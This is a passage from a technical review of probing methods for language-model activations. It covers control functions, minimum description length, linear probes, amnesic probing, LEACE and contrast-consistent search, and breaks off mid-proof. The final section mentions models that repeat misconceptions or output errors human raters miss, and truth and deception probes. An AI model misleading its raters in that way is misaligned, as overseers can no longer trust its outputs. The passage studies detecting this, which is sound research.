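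### Experiments in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues replaced control tasks with control functions. Instead of randomising the labels, a control function keeps them and reduces the activation to something less informative, here a vector that depends only on the word type. The gain is the information lost in the reduction:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) ≈ H_q(T|c(R)) − H_q(T|R)

They used two such functions. One returned the word's fastText vector, a static vector learned from large amounts of text, and the other gave each word an arbitrary code. They probed the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, including Basque and Urdu. For each estimate they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen settings and kept the best. The table gives the uncertainty in bits for three of the languages, first with no input and then with each kind of input. A dependency label is the grammatical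 relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object.

| Task | Language | No input | BERT | fastText | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Part of speech | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Dependency label | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
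| Dependency label | Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.50 |
| Dependency label | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8%. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

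That conclusion depends on the denominator. The percentages are shares of the total uncertainty, and knowing the word removes most of that. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of what remained with fastText.

For Turkish part-of-speech tagging, BERT's measured gain is −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because the activation identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative value to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. The same difficulty explains why the two controls differ. A fastText vector and an arbitrary code both identify the word, so they should carry the same information about its tag, yet in English they leave 0.39 and 0.64 bits. A good part of the result therefore reflects ease of extraction, even though the experiment was designed to measure information.

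### The dichotomy defended

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, accepted the framework but not the conclusion. They rearranged the same equation:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

The task fixes H(T), so a low cross-entropy can come from a representation that carries a lot of information or from a probe that comes close to the true probabilities. Hewitt and Liang described both possibilities, which correspond to different terms in the equation.

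The defence is stronger when combined with the result that every layer holds the same information as the sentence. If I(T;R) is the same for all layers, any difference in cross-entropy between them must come from the KL term, which depends on how close a particular probe, with a particular amount of training data, gets to the best possible prediction. Researchers who compare layers by their probes' scores are therefore comparing ease of extraction, whether or not they mean to. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a good score on new data proves the information is present, but its presence was never in doubt, so the score is useful only as evidence of something else.

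Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of selecting a probe. When both use cross-entropy, each criterion has an error of the form KL(p‖q) − KL(p_c‖q_c), where the subscript c marks the control, and the two errors differ only by terms that do not affect the choice of probe. Treating these terms as irrelevant assumes that the control destroys every connection between activation and label, but both original controls preserve the link with the word type. How well a probe fits the control therefore depends on the probe's size, and selectivity was meant to detect this dependence.

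Their experiments also provide only weak support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is about as high as the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. But those correlations were only between 0.06 and 0.18, so matching them is very weak evidence of agreement.

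### Description length: charging for the probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a way to measure how easily information can be extracted. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for every word in a corpus, but only Alice has the tags. She wants to send the tags to Bob in as few bits as possible.

If Alice and Bob share a probe, Alice can use short codes for the tags the probe gives high probability. A tag with probability q takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. The total over the corpus is the probe's cross-entropy loss, which is the measure Pimentel and colleagues used. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must also use bits to get it to him. The description length is the total number of bits for the tags and the probe.

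The variational code pays for the probe explicitly. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that need to be exact and broad for weights that don't. The total length is

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ q(yᵢ|hᵢ)]

where E_β is an average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second the cost of the tags. Precise weights are expensive and vague ones cheap. Because training minimises the sum, it removes hidden units that save fewer bits on the tags than they cost to send.

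The online code never transmits any weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any help from a probe. Both of them train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses it to encode the next block, up to 0.2% of the corpus. They retrain on everything sent so far, and she encodes the block up to 0.4%, and so on, until a probe trained on half the corpus encodes the other half. The length is

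L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ qᵢ(block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K is the number of different tags, and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Here the price of a complicated rule is the poor predictions made before the probe has learned it. A property that a probe can pick up from a few hundred examples gets a short code.

### ELMo's first layer again

Voita and Titov returned to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, with ELMo's activations and the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The training data has 950,028 words and 45 tags. Sent with no knowledge of the activations, each tag costs log₂ 45 ≈ 5.492 bits, and the whole corpus costs

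950,028 × 5.492 ≈ 5,217,400 bits

which is 5,095 kilobits at 1,024 bits per kilobit. This uniform code is the standard of comparison. The table gives the lengths of the other codes in kilobits, with the real tags first and the control tags second. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free input layer.

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
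| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1 the accuracies are only 5.6 points apart, but the code for the control tags is more than five times as long. Dividing 5,095 by 85 gives a compression of about 60 for the real tags (59.76 from the unrounded length), and dividing it by 470 gives about 10.8 for the control tags. On average, a real tag takes 0.09 bits and a control tag takes 0.51. The probe also shrank much further on the real task. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, 55 and 35 remained for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control tags.

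On layer 0, the code for the random tags is over 60% longer than the code for the real ones, even though the probe is more accurate on the random tags. Accuracy alone would suggest that the random tags are better encoded.

Some of the gap comes from the design of the control. Random tags for thousands of different words form a long list with no pattern, and Alice has to send that list whatever the activations are like. The rise from 267 to 612 kilobits between layers 0 and 2 is more informative, because the list is the same for both layers. It supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that words are harder to identify from later layers.

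Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. With one random seed the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, and with another the order reversed, but the description lengths for the two layers remained clearly different.

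The method also separates trained from untrained networks. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer, with a code length of 209 kilobits, and 95.7% on the same layer with random weights, with a code length of 273 kilobits. The code length for the context-free vectors was 483 kilobits, so even a random mixture of neighbouring words evidently makes the tags much easier to extract.

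In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) objected that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. Lengths can be compared only when they are computed on the same labelled corpus. Description length penalizes a probe's complexity instead of setting an arbitrary cap on its size, but the result still depends on the kind of probe chosen and, in the variational code, on the chosen prior distribution over its weights.

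Pimentel and Cotterell proposed measuring how much information a learner can extract after seeing N examples. This revised the 2020 argument, which they now said applied only in the limit of unlimited data. With N fixed, processing can increase the extractable information, and using a representation can even make predictions worse. On very small samples, probes given BERT-type activations predicted English dependencies worse than a learner that knew only how common each answer was, because the probes overfitted the large vectors. As N grew, the information extractable from random word vectors in English slowly approached that from fastText, as it should if both identify the same words.

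### What justifies a linear probe

A linear probe fits into this picture as one particular limit on the reader. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, use an existing measure called V-information. It resembles mutual information, but the predictions have to come from a chosen family of functions V:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach. If the family includes the true probabilities, the extractable information equals ordinary mutual information. If the family contains only linear classifiers, it is the information a linear classifier could extract, which is 0 bits in the two-entry example above and 1 bit after the extra layer. A linear probe's score on new data estimates this quantity.

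It is hard to say why anyone should care about that family. Pimentel and Cotterell thought that restricting probes to linear ones "seems arbitrary". The complaint is fair when a researcher picks a linear probe out of habit, or only because it has few parameters.

Alain and Bengio had a reason to use a linear probe, but it applied only to the activations just before the last layer. The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes those activations to be linearly separable. They wrote that any linear separability in earlier layers is only a by-product. The 2022 paper generalises this reason into a rule that a probe should have the same architecture as a component if the aim is to find out what information that component could extract. A linear probe is then the right choice wherever the component is linear.

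Linear probes also have some justification in the middle of a transformer. Attention heads, which move information between token positions, and the feed-forward blocks between attention layers both begin by multiplying each activation by matrices of weights. Each resulting number is a weighted sum of the activation's entries (usually after rescaling), which is what a linear probe computes. So if a linear probe can extract a property, the next component could also extract it in one step.

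A failed linear probe is harder to interpret, because a network's components do more than compute weighted sums. An attention head multiplies pairs of these sums, and a feed-forward block passes them through a non-linear function. In the 2022 study, a probe with the form of a single attention head extracted from BERT up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the grammatical tree of an English sentence. A more restricted version, of a kind common in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits. However, BERT's own attention heads produced nothing much like those trees, so the probe measured what a head could extract rather than what BERT's heads do.

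In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) give a different argument for linear probes. They prove that if two models produce identical output scores, then under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A probe's success shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent models a researcher uses. The only families of probes that meet this requirement and have a limited number of parameters are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the simplest useful case, but the proof also allows higher degrees, and degree-2 probes raised AUROC by 17 to 20 points on a task about agreement between tokens. The proof covers only the final layer.

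Such restrictions are also needed in experiments that alter activations, even though these test what the model does and not just what a classifier can predict. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that matches a network to a proposed algorithm by swapping parts of its activations between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. It shows that if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then under reasonable assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In experiments on a language task, flexible maps achieved a perfect match even with models whose weights were random, while linear maps came close only once the model had been trained. Using a linear map still doesn't guarantee that the match is real, because *Parasite Features* (2026) reports linear maps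 that imitated a proposed variable by linking features with no causal connection.

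## Information that is encoded but not used

A probe can accurately predict a property that the model never uses, and neither high selectivity nor a short description length rules this out. In 2020 two groups tested for this directly. One trained models on tasks that didn't require a property and then probed for it. The other deleted properties from a trained model and measured how much worse the model became at its own task.

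### Probing for a tense that never varies

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They called this a control dataset. Unlike a control task, which changes the probe's labels, a control dataset changes the model's training data so that a property has the same value in every example and cannot help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of the ordinary data, in which tense varies.

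They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell past tense from present in each model's sentence vectors. They used different tense-carrying words in the probe's training and test data, so memorising words could not help. They repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, first for the model trained on ordinary data and then for the model trained on data where the property was constant. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions.

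| Sentence encoder | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.36 / 82.20 | 76.55 / 75.69 | 75.49 / 74.38 |
| BiLSTM, averaged over words | 82.93 / 82.79 | 79.53 / 78.81 | 76.11 / 75.48 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.43 / 78.44 | 81.52 / 78.90 | 72.65 / 72.82 |

Guessing would give 50%. The two figures in a pair never differ by more than 2.7 points, so the score cannot distinguish a model that may use tense from one that had no reason to learn it. The rules for detecting tense agreed with the probing benchmark's labels on only 89% of sentences, so the filtering was imperfect, but a few stray present-tense sentences are unlikely to explain why the scores are almost identical.

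Much of the information came from the word vectors. The models started from GloVe, a set of static vectors learned from a large body of text, in which different forms of a verb already have different vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaged BiLSTM from random word vectors and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. A probe of a model trained for inference therefore partly measures information learned in an earlier training task. Holding tense constant made little difference even with random starting vectors. The probe's accuracy was 63.75% on ordinary data and 63.07% on the control data.

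They also built an artificial task in which the probed property was assigned purely at random. The inputs were strings of the letters a and b, and one string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half the strings. The c was unrelated to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when they made the sentence vectors smaller.

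This is less surprising given the proof that transformers almost never give two prompts the same activations. The BiLSTMs here have a different architecture, but they may also keep information about the input unless training pushes them to discard it or they lack the capacity to store it. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use probes to pinpoint the information a model relies on. They suggested suppressing a property instead and checking whether the model still performs its task. If it does, it did not need the property, but they warned that if it fails, the suppression may have destroyed something else.

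### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on the smaller version of BERT, whose activations have 768 entries. They deleted a property from the last layer's activations, passed the altered activations to the component that predicts words, and counted how many predictions were still right.

They deleted properties by iterative nullspace projection. First they trained a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights define directions in activation space, and the method flattens the activations along each of them. For a single direction ŵ of length 1, this means

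h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

After this step h′·ŵ is zero for every activation, so that classifier can no longer use the activations to predict the property. But the property might still be predictable from other directions, so they trained a new classifier on the projected activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until the latest classifier's accuracy was within one point of always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one direction per label, so a property with 41 labels loses 41 directions per round.

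Almost any change to the activations does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they restored the correct label after the deletion and retrained the word-prediction component. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the drop. The table shows their main results in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right before | After random removal | After targeted removal | With label restored |
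|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Type of name | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

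A probe can predict with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information did not reduce the model's own prediction accuracy. Deleting the coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered that accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than five.

The mistakes BERT made after the deletion also fit the loss of part-of-speech information. In the paper's examples, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". In a version of the experiment that hid each word from BERT, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice much more for determiners, because there are only a handful of them and thousands of nouns.

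Here, "not used" means only that BERT's word-prediction component, the one part that comes after the last layer, does not need phrase boundaries. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to output, which explains the 94% starting accuracy. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.19%. Both losses were small, but larger than those from random removal. Deleting phrase boundaries had a larger effect when Elazar and colleagues did it in middle layers. BERT seems to use the boundaries there and have little need for them by the end.

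Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value. Six properties are too few to support a general claim from this often-cited result, because a rank correlation on six points has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The method also removed between 22 and 738 directions depending on the property, and Elazar and colleagues said that such differences make it hard to rank properties by importance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not imply use.

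### When random damage is worse

For dependency labels, nullspace projection removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, so little of the original activation can have survived. Removing random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the chosen ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties and compared nullspace projection with two gentler methods.

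The first of these, mean projection, trains no classifier. For each label, it removes the direction between the mean of the examples with that label and the mean of all the others. One pass is enough, so it removes 41 directions for the dependency labels, while their run of nullspace projection removed 779. The other method, LEACE, also uses class averages but makes a smaller change. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after targeted removal and then after random removal. Accuracy before any removal was 94.12%.

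| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With nullspace projection, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those losses don't show whether BERT uses the property. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal did almost no damage, and targeted removal did more in every case. For fine part of speech, the original study had found that targeted removal did more damage than random removal even with nullspace projection. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not reproduce that result, which they attributed largely to randomness in classifier training.

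BERT does use parts of speech and dependency labels to predict words, as the original study concluded, but the effect is smaller than it reported. Deleting the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in that study, but by only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Most of the original drop therefore came from other information that the study's method also removed.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported single runs and had no access to the original data for phrase boundaries and names. They said that nullspace projection "does not work" for those properties and expected no better from the other methods. But when deleting a property doesn't harm the model's performance, this can also mean that the model doesn't use the property, as Elazar and colleagues had concluded. Their interpretation seems better for phrase boundaries, because the last classifier had fallen to the level of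 guessing and collateral damage is unlikely to hide a real loss in performance, though it can cause a false one. Nobody has yet confirmed this result with the newer methods.

### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure in *LEACE*, the source of the EleutherAI proof mentioned in the first section. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. One half of the proof is short. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the classifier can do no better than if every example had the same activation, in which case it could only make a constant guess.

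Erasure therefore only has to bring the class means together. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a property with two values it can be written as

r(h) = h − θ · (s(h) − s(μ)) / (s(μ⁺) − s(μ⁻))

As before, θ is the difference between the class means μ⁺ and μ⁻, and μ is the overall mean. The score s(h) is (Σ⁻¹θ)·h, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. This assumes that Σ has an inverse. Every activation moves along θ, and its score determines how far.

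In the worked example from the first section, θ is (3, 1) and the overall mean is (2.5, 1.5). The score is proportional to 5h₁ − h₂, which subtracts some h₂ for the same reason logistic regression did. The two class means score 18 and 4, and the overall mean scores 11. The first true statement, (3, 1), scores 14. This is 3 above the overall mean, and the class means are 14 apart, so the statement moves by 3/14 of θ.

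| Statement | Before | 5h₁ − h₂ | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 14 | (2.36, 0.79) |
| True | (4, 3) | 17 | (2.71, 2.57) |
| True | (5, 2) | 23 | (2.43, 1.14) |
| False | (1, 0) | 5 | (2.29, 0.43) |
| False | (2, 2) | 8 | (2.64, 2.21) |
| False | (0, 1) | −1 | (2.57, 1.86) |

Both classes now average (2.5, 1.5). The points moved a mean squared distance of 3.2, compared with 3.4 for flattening the same data straight along θ around its mean. This difference grows when the entries of an activation are more strongly correlated.

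The guarantee covers the losses that training minimises, but not every way of scoring a detector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, points out that a linear score can still carry information under AUROC when the class means are equal. Here, if h₂ is the score after erasure, a true statement outranks a false one in five of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.56.

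Belrose and colleagues also repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still beat guessing, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of method changed which layer seemed to matter most.

LEACE does so little damage that it can be applied at every layer of a model, starting from the first and refitting each time on activations already changed by the earlier deletions. "LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" did this with parts of speech in seven LLaMA and Pythia models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss on text prediction rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between activation entries raised it to 3.24,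 so a researcher who had used only that eraser would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

Even the LEACE figures may be too high for some models. The largest Pythia model's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do at least that well, so the deletion probably also pushed the activations into a range where later layers work badly.

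LEACE also removes only the information that a linear classifier can find, and later layers can use information that such a classifier misses. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that, in general, no practical method can hide a property from every possible classifier without badly damaging the other information in the activation.

### Removing one direction

Many researchers use a simpler test than any of these. They train a probe for a property, remove the probe's one direction while the model runs, and check whether performance drops. If it does, they conclude that the model needs the property, and if not, that the property is encoded but unused. *Refit the Probe* shows that neither conclusion follows.

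In its main example, a property y, which is 0 or 1, appears twice in the activation, so h = (y, y), and the probe happens to read the first entry. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), which erases one copy of y but not the information. The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry with perfect accuracy. If the model also reads the first entry, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it depends completely on y.

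The remedy is to train a new probe on the altered activations before drawing any conclusion. The paper did this for five kinds of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones (parity), the result of a series of permutations, and the current depth of nested brackets. After one direction was removed, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 trained networks. For the transformer on the bracket task, the removal reduced the model's own accuracy by almost a third, while the new probe still scored 100%.

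On parity and permutations, removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance, which suggested that the models don't use the property. The paper then used nullspace projection to remove many directions, and the results reversed that conclusion. Removing the larger set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

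The tenth combination was Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, on parity. Its average loss was 46%, but this varied widely between training runs. In one run, deleting 23 directions was enough to bring a new probe down to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, and the model lost nothing. That run shows a linearly readable property that the model can do without, at least at that layer.

LEACE can erase a property with two values by removing only one direction because it uses the difference between the class means. In the two-entry example, the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so LEACE moves the activations along (1, 1) and erases both copies at once. A fitted probe can settle on any direction that separates the classes, and removing one of these usually leaves some of the information behind. This also explains why nullspace projection removed so many directions on parity, where it took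 between 66 and 100 of the 128 available on average and often did not finish. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of the 16 attempted deletions reached chance. Repeating the tests with LEACE would show how much of the loss was due to removing so many directions.

Researchers still publish claims that a property is encoded but unused, some more convincing than others. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could recover the nesting depth, but removing the directions they found had almost no effect. By itself, this result is open to the objection from *Refit the Probe*. But the researchers also blocked the attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener, and accuracy fell by 97 points, compared with 1.4 when they blocked a random link.

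The two studies disagree about depth less than they seem to. The networks in *Refit the Probe* had to output the depth, so they could hardly avoid using it. Choosing the right closing bracket depends on which bracket is open, not on how many are. But further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the depth directions help the attention layer find the right opening bracket, even though the task doesn't strictly require depth.

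The same objection now applies to truth probes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of components. They found that the components a truth probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answer.

### What the critics asked for

Belinkov, who had co-written both the early study of sentence vectors with Adi and the control-dataset paper, reviewed the debate in 2021. He called the gap between the probe and the model's own task a main limitation of the method, but he also reported evidence that probes can find information a model uses. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that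 models were more likely to act on a property when its description length was short.

Belinkov concluded that probes cannot support absolute claims about the quality of a representation, but with good controls they can support relative ones, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another. Interventions can show which properties a model uses. He advised researchers to choose the controls that suit their question and did not insist that every study run all of them. He also noted that probing had seldom helped anyone build a better model.

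The other critics also mostly wanted to reform probing. Hewitt and Liang proposed a better way to choose probes, Voita and Titov a better measure, and Elazar and colleagues closer scrutiny of causal claims. Ravichander and colleagues came closest to calling for an end to probing when they wrote that future work should "refine or move beyond the probing paradigm", but they still recommended probes for finding out what information a representation makes available to other systems.

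Some evidence suggests that researchers then probed less, at least when studying grammar. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntactic knowledge in transformers. They counted 27 probing studies of BERT-type models in 2022 and 11 in 2023. They suggest that the drop may be due to growing awareness of the method's limits, and to Belinkov's review in particular.

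The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others. The total number of papers on syntax also peaked in 2022, and researchers were moving from BERT to models that generate text. The falling total cannot explain all of the decline, because Graichen and colleagues found that probing also declined relative to other methods. But they counted a paper as "mechanistic" if it investigated a model's internal workings, even if it also used probes. Probing was one of the two most common techniques in those 140 papers, so some of the decline comes from classifying papers that used probes as mechanistic. Their review also covers only syntax, so it does not count the probes for truth and deception that began to appear in late 2022.

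The critics' warnings have lasted better than their remedies. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues still introduced probing with the two standard cautions, that a probe may memorise words and that a model may not use what a probe finds. But only 19% of the work in the syntax review used interventions, and many researchers who intervene still use older tools. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited nullspace projection, and 59 that cited amnesic probing, without mentioning the newer mean projection or LEACE.

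## Finding truth in activations without labels

Researchers who probed for grammar could look up the right answers in an annotated corpus. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted a method for questions whose answers people get wrong or can't check. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may output errors the raters miss. Burns and colleagues thought such a model might still represent internally which statements are true, because truth is useful for many of the tasks it learns. They tried to find that representation without labels, since a probe trained on human labels could also learn the labelers' mistakes.

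### Contrast-consistent search

Their method replaces labels with the logical fact that a clear yes-or-no question cannot have both answers. Each question becomes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No". One text is true and the other false, but the data has no label showing which.

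The two members of each pair also differ in their last word, and a probe could detect just that difference. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation from every h⁻. Both groups then have an average of zero, and by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier can tell "Yes" from "No" better than chance.

A linear probe converts the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ = σ(w·h⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(w·h⁻ + b). Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

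consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the confidence loss requires at least one of the two to be low.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
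| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means "Yes".

The last row is the same probe with the signs of w and b reversed. Its average is 0.15, so it gives the opposite answer. Its loss is slightly lower, but only because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 and not outputs near 1, which has nothing to do with truth. The method can sort questions into two groups without showing which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues suggested identifying the groups by taking two statements from different groups and testing the claim that both are true. One of the statements must be false, so the claim is false and its group should be "No". In their experiments, however, they used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set.

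### The first results

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested its probe on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration that shifted the threshold so that half the answers fell on each side. Logistic regression trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude one model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The probe's lead varied widely between models. On T5 it scored 71.5% against 58.8% for the model's answers, but on RoBERTa it was about two points behind.

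Burns and colleagues tested the case that motivated their work by putting absurd questions and answers before each prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. The prefix had a large effect on only one of the six models, UnifiedQA, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may therefore have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The probe was also robust only when it read UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that processes the input. On the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The study did not include a model that was lying, because the researchers knew of no suitable test.

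The method answers Hewitt and Liang's objection that a probe may learn its task from the labels, because it trains without any. It uses the test labels only to choose the sign, which determines which of the probe's two answers counts as true. Choosing the sign this way would raise the average accuracy of random guessing on 400 two-answer questions only from 50% to 52%.

But labels also tell a probe which property to look for. Without them, the probe can find some other cue that happens to vary in the data instead of truth. The objection that a model may not use what a probe finds still applies.

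### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy their consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the question can do so. Let g(q) be 1 if question q has an odd number of words and 0 otherwise, and let the probe output

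p⁺ = g(q) and p⁻ = 1 − g(q)

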